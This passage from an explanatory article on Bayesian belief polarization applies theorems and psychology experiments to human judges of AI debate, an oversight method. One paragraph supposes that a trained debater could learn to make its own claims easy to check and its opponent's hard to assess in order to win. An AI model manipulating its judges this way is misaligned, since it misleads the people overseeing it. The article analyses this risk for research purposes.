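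At the end of each game, the students learned how the whole group had bet, which should have led rational people who trusted each other's reasoning to agree. They still disagreed in 9 of 24 games. On average, students gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight of other people's. This bias was concentrated in about a fifth of the students, who had already favoured one answer after the private draw, when they had no reason to.

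Most judges in Michael and colleagues' short-story debates also started undecided. In a debate about the real world, an undecided judge may still have firm beliefs about the sources the debaters will cite.

### Questions about a matter of degree

Judges can also diverge without distrusting anyone. In a second network for the death-penalty experiment, Jern and colleagues let V be the strength of the deterrent effect, from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). "The death penalty is effective" means that V is 3 or 4. A study reports the true strength with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. Alice's probabilities for strengths 1 to 4 are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and Bob's are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

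Alice and Bob read one study that reports a very weak effect and one that reports a very strong effect. This pair of results has a probability of 0.07 if the true strength is 1 or 4, but only 0.01 if it is 2 or 3, so both of them shift belief from 2 and 3 to 1 and 4. Alice's probability that the death penalty is effective rises from 0.80 to 0.85, and Bob's falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

The judges diverge here because a scale has been divided into two answers. Alice's probability for the weakest effect also rose, from 0.10 to 0.13, so her beliefs as a whole did not simply shift towards a stronger effect. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) describes a general theorem by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff. If two Bayesians hold beliefs about a single finite scale and agree on what the evidence means at each point of it, no shared evidence can shift the whole of one person's beliefs up the scale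 and the whole of the other's down. Debates with two permitted answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", often divide a scale in this way. Asking the judge for a quantity would at least show what had happened.

### Which evidence can divide two people

In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) model a claim that is true or false and a separate "ancillary matter" that has two possible states. They prove that a piece of evidence can make some pair of people diverge if and only if the evidence is equivocal or unbalanced.

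Evidence is equivocal if it supports the claim in one state of the ancillary matter and counts against it in the other. The pair of studies that Alice and Bob read is equivocal because its probabilities are 0.09 and 0.25 in one state and the reverse in the other. Neither study alone is equivocal or unbalanced, so by this theorem neither could make any two people diverge.

Benoît and Dubra's own example also concerns the death penalty, but here the ancillary matter is why states adopt it. Some people think states adopt it because murder is already rising there. They would have expected murder to keep rising, so a study in which it later rose in one such state and fell in another mildly supports deterrence for them. Others think states adopt it for unrelated political reasons. They would have expected murder to fall almost everywhere anyway, so for them the same study counts mildly against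 deterrence. Two people both start with a 50% probability that the death penalty deters murder, but one gives a 17.1% probability that rising murder is the reason for adoption, and the other gives 1.3%. After one such study, their probabilities of deterrence are 50.1% and 47.9%, and after a second they are 53.0% and 46.2%.

Unbalanced evidence is more likely in one state of the ancillary matter than in the other, whether or not the claim is true. It can divide people by changing how they interpret earlier evidence. Suppose the second study had found that murder rose in both states. Taken alone, this counts against deterrence. But it also suggests that states adopt the death penalty in response to rising murder, which makes the first study look more favorable to deterrence. The first person's probability rises slightly to 50.2%, while the other's falls. The effect is tiny in this example,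 and Benoît and Dubra show that unbalanced evidence cannot polarize a whole population unless it is also equivocal.

The ancillary matter can itself be one of the disputed questions. In Danenberg's example, two people disagree about whether liberal or conservative policy is best on the economy and on immigration. One gives the liberal answer a probability of 5/8 on each question, and the other gives it 3/8. Both then learn that the two questions have the same answer. This favours neither side, yet the first person's probability rises to 3/4 on both questions and the second's falls to 1/4. Danenberg also proves that no shared evidence can make two Bayesians diverge in a stronger sense that covers combinations of answers as well as each answer separately.

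### How often this happens

It would matter less if divergence needed carefully chosen numbers. To find out, Jern and colleagues filled in the tables of the Family 2 networks at random, 20,000 times for each setting, and drew separate random priors for two people. In one setting, most probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and in the other, all values were equally likely. The two people diverged in this share of trials:

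| Network | Probabilities mostly near 0 or 1 | All values equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| V and H separately affect the evidence | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| V affects both H and the evidence, and H affects the evidence | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| V, with four values, is the only link between H and the evidence | 11.7% | 10.0% |

So divergence doesn't depend on contrived numbers. But the percentages are much weaker evidence of how often people diverge in ordinary life, because a trial counted if both people's beliefs moved by more than 0.00001, a shift too small for any judge to notice, and real beliefs are not random draws. Jern and colleagues suggested collecting networks for everyday problems and counting how many lead to divergence, but did not do this. They predicted only that divergence is relatively likely where more than two variables matter.

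Debates usually meet that condition, because debaters quote sources and each quotation makes the judge's trust in its source relevant. Only experiments with real judges can settle whether two judges' trust differs enough to put their likelihood ratios on opposite sides of 1.

### From pairs to groups

In the same simulations, people moved towards each other exactly as often as they moved apart, as Jern and colleagues proved they would. This is easiest to see in the network where V and H are separate roots. Whether a person's belief in H rises or falls then depends only on what they believe about V. The simulation drew their beliefs about V and H independently, so the believer in H was as likely to move down as up.

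If real people were like this, evidence would divide some pairs and bring just as many closer together, so groups would not move apart. A group splits along its existing lines only if those who already believe the claim also tend to hold the auxiliary beliefs that make new evidence favour it. Many psychologists have attributed this tendency to bias, arguing that people adopt whatever auxiliary belief protects their opinion.

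Benoît and Dubra explain this divergence without assuming bias, using the example of nuclear deterrence. Suppose people have formed their opinions of deterrence from earlier false alarms that officials caught in time. Those who think working safeguards matter most were reassured, and those who think the breakdown matters most were alarmed. A report of another false alarm will move each group further in the same direction, because their opinions already reflect these auxiliary beliefs about what matters most.

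They proved that a population whose members all know the same body of evidence will split completely along the lines of their existing opinions if and only if the new evidence is equivocal and similar to the old. "Similar" means that the same state of the ancillary matter makes both the old and the new evidence more favorable to the claim. Unfamiliar kinds of evidence will also divide people, but along lines unrelated to their earlier opinions. They cite some support from existing experiments but caution against overstating it, because those experiments weren't designed to test the theory.

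This complicates the choice of judges. Under the theorem, experts who know the same literature and still disagree should diverge most clearly when a debater cites more of it. A developer might avoid this by having debaters use unfamiliar evidence. But judges would still diverge, and asking for their opinions beforehand would no longer show which way each would move.

### Can such a model explain anything?

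An obvious objection is that one can fit a network like this to almost any disagreement after the fact, by inventing a variable that reverses the meaning of the evidence and giving the two people opposite beliefs about it. Jern and colleagues fitted two different networks to the death-penalty experiment, and only one assumes that people suspect researchers of bias. They wrote, "We do not claim that either account is the correct explanation," and claimed only that such accounts are plausible and that the existing data could not rule them out. This shows that divergence alone doesn't prove irrationality, but it doesn't show that any actual group diverged rationally.

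They also point out that the theory rules out some behaviour. A gambler who grows more convinced after every spin that a roulette wheel favours red, whether the ball lands on red, black or green, cannot be a Bayesian with any set of beliefs. The average of a Bayesian's possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one seems beforehand, must equal the prior. So if some results would make a Bayesian more confident, others must make them less confident.

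The same constraint applies to Alice. If her beliefs make it rational for her to grow more confident after one study on each side, they also require her confidence to fall from 0.80 to 0.54 after two studies that find no deterrence. If it stayed at 0.80, this network could not explain her reasoning. Researchers can therefore test this kind of explanation by showing people other combinations of evidence, or by asking about their auxiliary beliefs before they see any evidence. They can also supply those beliefs themselves, as Jern and colleagues did in an experiment with partly favourable results.

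A developer needs to know whether a judge's mistake was rational because the remedy depends on it. If the judge relied on a false belief about the health agency, the judge should change the verdict when a debater disproves that belief. Disproving it may not help if the judge adopted it to protect an opinion, since the judge can adopt another belief for the same purpose.

### Different priors and different models

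So far the two people have used the same network and differed only in their priors. If they also disagree about how the variables are related, they can draw almost any conclusions from the same data, which is why Jern and colleagues set this case aside.

The line between having different models and having different priors is not sharp. *Bayesian Belief Polarization* gives the example of an employee who scores 50 on an aptitude test. One manager knows that the maximum is 60, while another assumes that the score is a percentage. One could say that the managers have different models of the test, or add a variable for the maximum score and say that they have different priors about it. The second description works as long as each manager can take the other possibility seriously.

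It fails when one person's model lacks the variable altogether, for example if they have never considered that states might adopt the death penalty because murder is rising. Mailath and Samuelson (2020) study people who reason with different, incomplete models of the same world in *Learning under Diverse World Views*. They find that such people often won't reach common beliefs by talking to each other unless their models have enough in common. A debater facing a judge like this has to introduce the missing variable before arguing about its value. That may take one sentence, and a second debater can provide this kind of help.

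Judges who share a model can also disagree. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes larger networks whose background variables include whole worldviews and the reliability of other people. Even when everyone agrees on the structure of the network and on how reliable the shared evidence is, different priors alone can split a population into factions.

In some apparent cases of divergence, the two people simply took in different evidence. *Belief patterns with information processing* (Vaccari, 2024) models people who can skim a report without effort or make the effort to read it closely. Suppose two people hold probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for a claim. Skimming shows weak evidence in its favour, which moves them to 0.78 and 0.39. The first person stops there, because the rest of the report is unlikely to change their decision and so isn't worth the effort. The second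 person reads on, finds stronger evidence against the claim, and drops to 0.14. If the first person had also read to the end, they would have fallen to 0.47, and the two would have moved in the same direction. The judges in Michael's experiment had a similar reason to stop once they felt sure, because extra rounds carried a penalty.

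## Whether more evidence brings judges together

If two judges differ only in their priors, enough independent studies will persuade them both, so a longer debate could bring them together. It may not help judges who disagree about what the studies mean. Several theorems in probability theory show that, under certain conditions, Bayesians who see the same evidence end up agreeing. Statisticians have long cited these theorems as a reason not to worry much about priors, but debates violate some of the conditions.

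### Evidence that can separate the possibilities

Joseph Doob proved the basic result in 1949. In the form that Danenberg uses, a Bayesian considers finitely many possible states of the world and gives each a probability above zero. The Bayesian observes an endless series of independent signals and knows how probable each signal is in each state. If no two states give the signals the same probabilities, the Bayesian's probability for the true state almost surely approaches 1. ("Almost surely" allows exceptions with total probability zero, such as a fair coin that lands heads forever.) If two judges meet these conditions, both of their probabilities for the true state approach 1, so their beliefs converge.

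The condition that no two states predict the same signals is called identification. The health agency's record shows what happens with and without it. Suppose that each year the agency either publishes a reassuring study or publishes nothing, and that both judges accept the probabilities of a reassuring study from the previous section:

| | Water safe | Water unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agency | 0.9 | 0.1 |
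| Dishonest agency | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In that example, more evidence brings the judges together. Both started at 0.5 for "safe", and one study moved the trusting judge (90% sure that the agency is honest) to 0.85 and the suspicious judge (10% sure) to 0.28. But if the agency publishes reassuring studies in nine of the first ten years, the trusting judge ends above 0.99 and the suspicious judge at 0.82. A dishonest agency hiding bad water would have published in only about half of those years, so even the suspicious judge comes to believe that the agency is honest.

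Now suppose the agency publishes in only one year out of ten. Two states predict exactly this record: an honest agency with unsafe water, and a dishonest agency with safe water and nothing to hide. Danenberg calls such a group of indistinguishable states the identified set, Γ. As the evidence accumulates, a Bayesian's probabilities approach the prior restricted to this set and rescaled to add up to 1:

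$$P_\infty(\theta)=\frac{P(\theta)}{P(\Gamma)}\quad\text{for each state }\theta\text{ in }\Gamma$$

The trusting judge gave the two states priors of 0.45 and 0.05, and so ends at 0.1 for "safe". The suspicious judge gave them priors of 0.05 and 0.45, and so ends at 0.9. No amount of additional evidence from the same record would change either number.

A different kind of evidence would bring the judges together. Suppose an independent laboratory tests the water, and both judges think a positive test for lead is four times as likely if the water is unsafe. Three positive tests lower the suspicious judge's probability that the water is safe from 0.9 to 0.12, and the trusting judge's to almost zero. This works because the probability of each result depends only on the water. If a debater persuades the suspicious judge that the laboratory also answers to the ministry, the judges can diverge again.

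### Agreeing about the evidence but not the verdict

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved another well-known theorem in 1962, about how two people's opinions merge. Its main condition is that neither person gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. If they keep receiving the same evidence, each is then certain that the largest difference between their probabilities, across all events, will shrink towards zero.

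Whether this theorem helps debate depends on which questions the evidence eventually settles. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, state it for evidence that in the end settles every question. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) point out in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that without this assumption, the theorem yields agreement only about future evidence. For example, the judges who watched the agency publish once in ten years both now expect a reassuring study about one year in ten, but they still give opposite verdicts on the water.

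Nielsen and Stewart also see no reason to treat the condition about zero probabilities as a requirement of rationality. They relax it slightly, so that the two people may disagree about what is possible, but only on questions that no finite amount of evidence could settle. Each person must then expect their opinions to either merge completely or end in maximal disagreement.

For example, two people may watch the same coin tosses after starting with different views of the coin. One gives a probability of 0.3 to the coin being exactly fair and spreads the other 0.7 evenly over all possible biases. The other spreads all their probability evenly, which leaves zero for exact fairness. The first person should give a probability of 0.7 to their opinions merging as the tosses continue, and 0.3 to their ending up at opposite extremes on whether the coin is exactly fair. Even then, both will expect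 about half of future tosses to land heads, so such a disagreement would rarely matter to a debate. A judge who gives zero probability to the agency being honest is a more practical worry, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

Two people's opinions can merge overall but move apart on the question being debated. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two polling experts learn which candidates won the primaries of two parties. The largest difference between their probabilities for any event falls from 0.63 to 0.33. Yet their probabilities that the first party will win the general election move apart, from 0.46 and 0.58 to 0.33 and 0.67.

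### Small doubts about what the evidence means

Acemoglu and colleagues show that judges may not come close to agreeing when identification holds only approximately. Even if both judges are nearly sure how reliable a kind of study is, no number of such studies is guaranteed to bring them nearly together.

Suppose one judge expects studies to be right 70% of the time and another expects 72%, and each allows for an error of half a percentage point. Each also assigns a tiny probability to the studies being uninformative, in which case any pattern of results is possible. The first judge's prior for a claim is 1/3 and the second's is 2/3. In a very long series, 70% of the studies support the claim. The first judge becomes almost certain that the claim is true. The second expected 72% from informative studies, so concludes that these are uninformative and returns to the prior of 2/3. Before the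 series starts, each judge is nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other will not.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that, for any model in which both people are certain how signals work, adding vanishingly small doubts about this can leave them in substantial disagreement in the long run. In their standard example, disagreement survives if the probability of surprising signal frequencies falls off slowly, as in a power law, but disappears if it falls off as fast as in a normal distribution.

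This result is less of a problem for debate when the judges nearly agree about the evidence to begin with. Telling 70% from 72% takes thousands of studies, and no debate contains that many. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the doubts are small enough, the two people's beliefs become very close and stay that way for a long time before they separate. Neither point applies when people disagree more at the start. A single study divided the judges who disagreed strongly about the health agency's honesty.

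Acemoglu and colleagues also explain why more evidence for one side can weaken its case. A university president hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work, and promotes a candidate who has three papers in it. Two more papers would strengthen the case, but 2,000 more would make the president start to doubt that the journal is so selective. A debater who cites too many perfect studies might make a judge doubt the studies in the same way.

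When evidence comes from interested parties, judges may disagree about how biased it is. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) shows that such disagreement can keep Bayesians from agreeing even when public information is abundant. Judges may also trust a source less because they disagree with it. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) simulates researchers who choose between two actions, share all their results, and give less weight to results from colleagues whose beliefs are far from their own. The simulated groups could split into stable camps, which usually made their beliefs less accurate. O'Connor and Weatherall think this discounting is justifiable but do not claim it is rational for an individual. A judge who discounted a debater for defending an answer the judge already doubted would learn less from each extra turn.

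### Diverging on two questions at once

*Polarization and Ambiguity* (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, 2011) begins with voters in a television studio watching a US presidential debate. The debate leaves them more convinced of their earlier views on whether the Democratic candidate will cut the deficit as promised. The previous section described the paper's theorem about two Bayesians who agree what the evidence means and consider the same points on a single finite scale possible. No shared evidence can shift the whole of one's beliefs up that scale and the whole of the other's down.

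The proof starts at the ends of the scale. A Bayesian raises the probability of a point if the evidence is more probable there than the Bayesian expected on average. The lower person can shift down only if the evidence is at least as probable at the bottom as at the top, and the higher person can shift up only if it is at least as probable at the top as at the bottom. Both conditions hold only if the evidence is equally probable at the two ends, and then neither person's probability for either end changes. Repeating the argument for points further in shows that no other probability changes either.

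Baliga and colleagues attribute the voters' behaviour to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the relevant probabilities, which leads people to hedge their predictions. People with sufficiently extreme and opposite beliefs can then move apart after a result that is equally probable whichever side is right, which a Bayesian would ignore. But they don't diverge after the results that most strongly favour one side.

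The theorem covers only one scale. Danenberg's two policy questions have four combinations of answers, and the probabilities of these combinations explain why people can diverge on both questions at once:

| | Liberal on both | Liberal on one only (two combinations) | Conservative on both | Liberal on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning person, before | 3/8 | 1/4 + 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
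| Left-leaning person, after | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Right-leaning person, before | 1/8 | 1/4 + 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Right-leaning person, after | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Learning that the two questions have the same answer rules out the mixed combinations and doubles the probability of each remaining one. The left-leaning person gave more probability to "liberal on both" than to "conservative on both", so doubling adds 3/8 to the first and only 1/8 to the second. For the right-leaning person, these increases are reversed. The numbers for immigration are the same, so the two people move apart on both questions, although their probabilities for each combination move in the same direction.

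The effect lasts because more evidence of this kind cannot show which of the two remaining states is true. Suppose the two people receive a series of independent reports that the answers match, each from a source that is right nine times out of ten. The left-leaning person's probability for the liberal answer on the economy rises from 0.625 to 0.725 after one report and 0.747 after two, and it approaches 0.75. The right-leaning person's falls from 0.375 to 0.275 and then 0.253, and it approaches 0.25. Each report widens the gap between them, which grows from 0.25 toward 0.5.

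Danenberg proves that with two questions and two answers each, this is essentially the only kind of evidence that can permanently divide people on both questions. Evidence that the answers are opposite would bring both people to 1/2 on each question. More generally, lasting divergence requires evidence that links the questions but leaves both extremes possible, and evidence that clearly favours one side cannot sustain it. Danenberg compares evidence that leaves both extremes possible to balanced news coverage, and cites a historical account of how the tobacco industry exploited broadcasters' duty of fairness to prolong doubt about the risks of smoking.

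Debaters have reasons to link questions in this way. For example, a debater might argue that the agency is either truthful about everything or truthful about nothing. If both judges accept this and neither learns which is true, their views may diverge on every question the agency has reported on.

### Judges who compare their verdicts

Judges might also learn from each other. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

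The theorem is about people who have seen different things. Suppose the suspicious judge once worked at the health agency, and the two judges would have agreed if they had had the same experience. Then the suspicious judge's low probability for "safe" is evidence that they know something the trusting judge doesn't, and the trusting judge should lower their own probability. But if the judges started with different priors, the trusting judge can attribute the low probability to what they see as a mistaken prior, and need not change their own.

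Economists often defend the assumption of a common prior by saying that people with a long shared experience will have learned the same things. Acemoglu and colleagues wrote partly to challenge this defence, since even small doubts about what signals mean can keep people's beliefs from converging.

### Why each side expects evidence to help

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that a Bayesian expects more informative evidence to bring another person's opinion closer, on average, to the Bayesian's own prior. Two people who disagree may therefore both welcome a longer debate. The theorem assumes that they know each other's priors and agree on how probable each result is in each possible state of the world. With more than two states, it also requires conditions on how the priors and the results relate to the states.

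Take Anne, who gives "safe" a probability of 0.9, and Bob, who gives it 0.1. A test of the water gives the right answer with probability 0.8. If it reports "safe", Bob rises to 0.31, and if it reports "unsafe", he falls to 0.03. Anne thinks the test will report "safe" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so she expects Bob's posterior to be

$$0.74\times0.31+0.26\times0.03\approx0.23$$

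Bob expects no change in his own opinion on average, but he expects Anne to fall from 0.90 to 0.77. With a test that is right 95% of the time, Anne expects Bob to reach 0.58. Both expect the gap between them to shrink from 0.80 to 0.67 with the weaker test and to 0.32 with the stronger one, but each thinks this will happen mostly because the other will move.

A developer who feels sure of the answer to a question is in Anne's position. They will expect debate to move judges towards that answer whether or not it is correct, so their expectation isn't evidence that debate works.

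The prediction of a shrinking gap can fail when judges disagree about the source. The two judges of the health agency both start at 0.5, with no gap between them. If the agency publishes a reassuring study, they move to 0.85 and 0.28. If it publishes nothing, they move to 0.17 and 0.60. The expected gap is about 0.5, whichever judge's beliefs are used to weight the two outcomes. Both judges could work this out in advance and agree that the agency's next decision will move them apart.

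### Can people predict their own polarization?

These judges can predict that they will disagree, even though neither can expect their own probability of "safe" to rise or fall on average. A Bayesian's possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the prior, so a judge who expected a debate to raise their probability should have raised it already. The judge may still think a small rise is likely if there is also a small chance of a large fall.

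In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that people routinely violate this rule. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. Most Oxford students accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements, roughly between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and most Harvard students rejected it. Cohen had no opinion, but he could predict which one he would form at each university. Choosing Oxford gave him no evidence about whether the distinction was sound, so on the standard Bayesian view it would be irrational for his opinion to shift in a direction he could foresee.

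Dorst thinks divergence can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person cannot be sure how they should respond to it. (Baliga and colleagues use "ambiguous" to describe unknown probabilities.) In one example, a person must decide whether any word fits a string of letters with gaps. Finding a word settles the question, but finding none is ambiguous because the person may have missed something obvious. Dorst argues that they should then stay close to their original 50% confidence that a word fits.

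Suppose half of such puzzles have a solution and the person finds half of the solutions. In a quarter of all puzzles, their confidence rises from 0.50 to 1. If it falls only to 0.47 in the others, their average confidence rises to 0.60. They can predict this rise before they start, and over many puzzles they will become confident that well over half have solutions. Each search still makes them more accurate on average, reducing their mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.18.

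A defender of the standard model can reply that someone who knows how often they miss a solution should lower their confidence to 1/3 after finding nothing. Their average confidence would then stay at 0.50, and their error would be slightly lower, at 0.17. Dorst's account applies only if it is rational to remain unsure what one's own evidence supports. Those who reject this can accept that people polarize predictably and conclude that people are irrational.

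Another dispute concerns people who are about to form political opinions. Such a newcomer may see no connection between two issues, such as abortion and gun control, and be 50% confident that the same party is right about both. But most committed people on either side accept that claim, because they think their own party is right about both. If the newcomer has an 80% chance of becoming at least 70% confident of it, their expected later confidence is at least 56%, above their current 50%, which breaks the rule. One reply is that the newcomer should already see the issues as linked, since a party that is right about one may be more likely to be right about the other. Another is that the newcomer may not yet know the parties' positions, though most people in that situation would.

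Dorst also argues that a speaker can predictably persuade people by making the evidence for one side less ambiguous than the evidence against it. This is a risk for debate because training rewards whatever wins, so a debater could learn to make its own claims easy to check and its opponent's hard to assess. A developer could test for this by asking judges before a debate what probability they expect to hold after it. If their forecasts are reasonable and regularly differ from their starting probabilities, the judges are not standard Bayesians.

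### Short debates and chosen evidence

Real debates fail many of the conditions behind these theorems:

| Result | What it requires | Whether debates meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Doob | Endless independent signals that separate all states | No. Debates are short, and disputes over a source can leave different states looking alike |
| Blackwell and Dubins | Neither judge rules out what the other considers possible, and the evidence settles the question | Open-minded judges can meet the part about possibilities, but the evidence may never settle the question |
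| Aumann | The same prior, and common knowledge of posteriors | Not if judges have different priors or vote separately |
| Baliga and colleagues | One scale, and agreement on what the evidence means | Not if judges also disagree about the source |
| Kartik and colleagues | Known priors, and agreement on what the evidence means | Not if judges also disagree about the source |

The signals are not independent, because debaters choose what to show. Suppose ten studies of the water exist, each right with probability 0.8, and both debaters have all ten. The debater arguing that the water is safe presents three favourable studies. A judge who treats them as random draws gives them a likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. But a debater can almost always find three favourable studies out of ten if the water is safe, and can find them 32% of the time if it is not, so the correct ratio is about 3. If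 the opponent also presents three unfavourable studies, the six together have a ratio of 1, and a careful judge should ignore them.

Two judges could disagree about the water after such a debate because only one of them allowed for this selection. More debates of the same length would not help, since the debaters could present the same six studies every time.

A longer debate helps here because the debaters eventually run out of studies to cite. If the water is safe, the most likely split is eight favourable studies and two unfavourable ones. If the debate has room for all ten, the likelihood ratio is 4 to the power of 6, or 4,096, which raises even a judge's initial 0.1 probability that the water is safe to 0.998. Milgrom and Roberts described this case, in which a rival with the same facts publishes whatever the other side leaves out. A strict limit, such as the three turns of 100 words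 in Carro's experiments, could hide the imbalance. But the calculation assumes that both judges trust the studies equally. If all ten come from the health agency and the judges disagree about its honesty, a longer debate may only give them more evidence to interpret in opposite ways.

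## Psychology experiments on people who read the same mixed evidence

Rational people can diverge in theory, but it takes experiments to find out whether real people do, and why. In the best-known experiment, by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), participants read one study that found that the death penalty deters crime and one that did not, and they reported moving apart afterward.

### The 1979 experiment

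Lord and colleagues first gave 151 Stanford undergraduates three questions in class: whether they favoured the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought the relevant research supported their view. They then chose 48 students with strong and consistent answers, 24 on each side. Guess and Coppock (2020), two political scientists who repeated the experiment, describe what the students did:

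1. They read the result of one study on a card and rated how much it had changed their views, from −8 to 8.
2. They read a second card, which described the study's method and the criticisms of it.
3. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, and explained their answers in writing.
4. They rated the change in their views again.
5. They repeated these steps with a study that had reached the opposite conclusion by a different method.

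Lord and colleagues had invented both studies. One compared crime rates before and after states adopted the death penalty. The other compared ten pairs of neighbouring states, one with the death penalty and one without. The researchers varied which method supported which conclusion, so a preference for one method could not explain the results.

In the updated version that Guess and Coppock used, one study compared ten pairs of neighbouring states and found more murders in the death-penalty state in eight of them. Critics replied that ten other pairs might have shown the opposite, so the researchers tried another ten, and seven of those agreed with the first result. A careful reader could have made the better objection that the difference is small, since the average murder rates in the study's table are 1.77 per 100,000 with the death penalty and 1.66 without it.

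Both groups preferred the study that agreed with them. On how well the researchers had done their work, supporters gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. The ratings of how convincing the studies were showed the same pattern. The students' reports of how their belief in deterrence had changed were more complicated:

| What the students had just read | Supporters | Opponents |
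|---|---|---|
| Result of the study that found deterrence | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| Result of the study that found none | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Details and criticisms of the study that found deterrence | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| Details and criticisms of the study that found none | +0.7 | −0.8 |

When students had seen only the results, each study shifted both groups' views in the same direction. The groups still moved apart overall, because each responded more to the study it liked. After the students read the details and criticisms, the two groups reported changes in opposite directions for each study. This second stage is more like a debate, in which an opponent points out the flaws in each piece of evidence.

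### Using a prior twice

Lord and colleagues accepted their students' unequal ratings, since a sensible reader would suspect a study that reported a miraculous virgin birth or a herbal cure for cancer. They gave the name "sin" to the next step, when the students took evidence they had already discounted because of their belief and used it as a reason to hold that belief more strongly. Biased assimilation is the combination of the unequal ratings and this second step.

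Suppose a supporter gives deterrence a probability of 0.8 and thinks any study has an even chance of being sound. A sound study reports the truth nine times out of ten, and an unsound one is right half the time. By Bayes' rule, the supporter should give a study that finds deterrence a 0.60 chance of being sound, and a study that finds none a 0.34 chance. These unequal ratings are rational. But the two studies have likelihood ratios of 7/3 and 3/7, which cancel out, so after reading both, the supporter should still give deterrence a probability of 0.8.

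The supporter would be wrong to put the new ratings back into the calculation, as if the first study had seemed more likely to be sound from the start. The likelihood ratios would then be 2.83 and 0.57, and the supporter's credence would rise to 0.87. The credence of an opponent who started at 0.2 and made the same mistake would fall to 0.13. They would diverge on balanced evidence because each had counted their prior twice.

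The unequal ratings alone therefore do not show bias. Showing bias also requires knowing how much people's beliefs changed and whether their other beliefs justified the change.

### Asking people how much they changed

In the 1979 experiment, students reported how much their own opinions had changed. To do this, they had to remember what they thought earlier and compare it with what they thought now. A supporter may also treat the question as another chance to express support, particularly after writing about the flaws in the opposing study. The alternative is to ask for people's opinions before and after they read the evidence and calculate the difference.

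In 2014, Guess and Coppock repeated the task online with 118 people, 50 supporters and 68 opponents. The self-reports again diverged. After the details and criticisms, supporters reported an average shift of 2.8 points towards deterrence, and opponents 3.5 points away from it. These shifts were about twice as large as in 1979, perhaps because participants answered with an on-screen slider. But Guess and Coppock got a different result when they compared the same people's opinions before and after.

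Miller, McHoskey and colleagues had raised this problem in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (1993). They and several later teams repeated the experiment and measured opinions before and after people read the evidence. According to Guess and Coppock, none of these replications found polarization. The unequal ratings have held up much better, and *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) treats them as well established.

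Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, wrote that researchers had been counting people as polarized both when their moderate opinions became more extreme and when they went from no opinion to a moderate one. They counted only the first change as genuine polarization, and found that it occurred, but infrequently, after people examined mixed evidence. A debate judge who moves from 0.5 to 0.7 has made the second kind of change, which debate is supposed to produce.

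Comparing people's answers before and after they read the evidence hides polarization among the people most likely to polarize. Someone who starts at 7 on a seven-point scale cannot give a more extreme answer afterward. Extreme answers to a single question are also partly due to chance, so the people who give them will tend to give milder answers the next time, whatever they read in between.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) tried to reduce these problems by combining six questions into one scale. They ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, on gun control and affirmative action. Students gave their opinions, rated four arguments on each side, and gave their opinions again. The arguments came from political parties and campaign groups such as the National Rifle Association, because Taber and Lodge suspected that earlier materials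 had been too dull to provoke a reaction. They told the students to be fair and to expect to explain the controversy to other students.

The third of students who knew most about politics did polarize on affirmative action, with their opinions becoming about 27% more extreme. Students with weak opinions did not polarize, and neither did those who rated the arguments most even-handedly.

The students who knew most or felt most strongly also spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. When Taber and Lodge asked students to list their thoughts about these arguments, almost all the thoughts were objections. Edwards and Smith had also found, in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), that people spend longer examining arguments against their beliefs and judge them weaker.

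These results suggest that better-informed judges may not diverge less. Taber and Lodge's explanation is that knowledgeable people have more facts to use against an argument. But each of their comparisons involved only about 40 students, and no group answered the questions twice without seeing arguments in between. In another part of the experiments, students chose which arguments to read, and the most knowledgeable picked their own side 70–75% of the time. Choosing this way may also polarize people, but students who choose differently aren't reading the same evidence.

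### Does unwelcome evidence backfire?

Polarization on mixed evidence led many researchers to expect a stronger effect, which they called backlash or backfire, in which evidence against people's opinions would make them hold those opinions more firmly. This would be worse for debate than stubbornness, because an honest debater who presented good evidence to a sceptical judge would make the judge more sceptical.

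Guess and Coppock tested this in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* with experiments that randomly assigned people to different evidence. The 1979 experiment had no comparison group because every student read one study on each side, so a change in opinion could have come from the evidence or from spending an hour thinking about the topic.

They ran three experiments:

| Topic | People | What they saw |
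|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 2,122 | Evidence for, evidence against, or nothing |
| Minimum wage | 1,170 | Two videos for, two against, one of each, or irrelevant videos |
| Death penalty | 683 | Two studies, each finding deterrence, the opposite, or no clear pattern |

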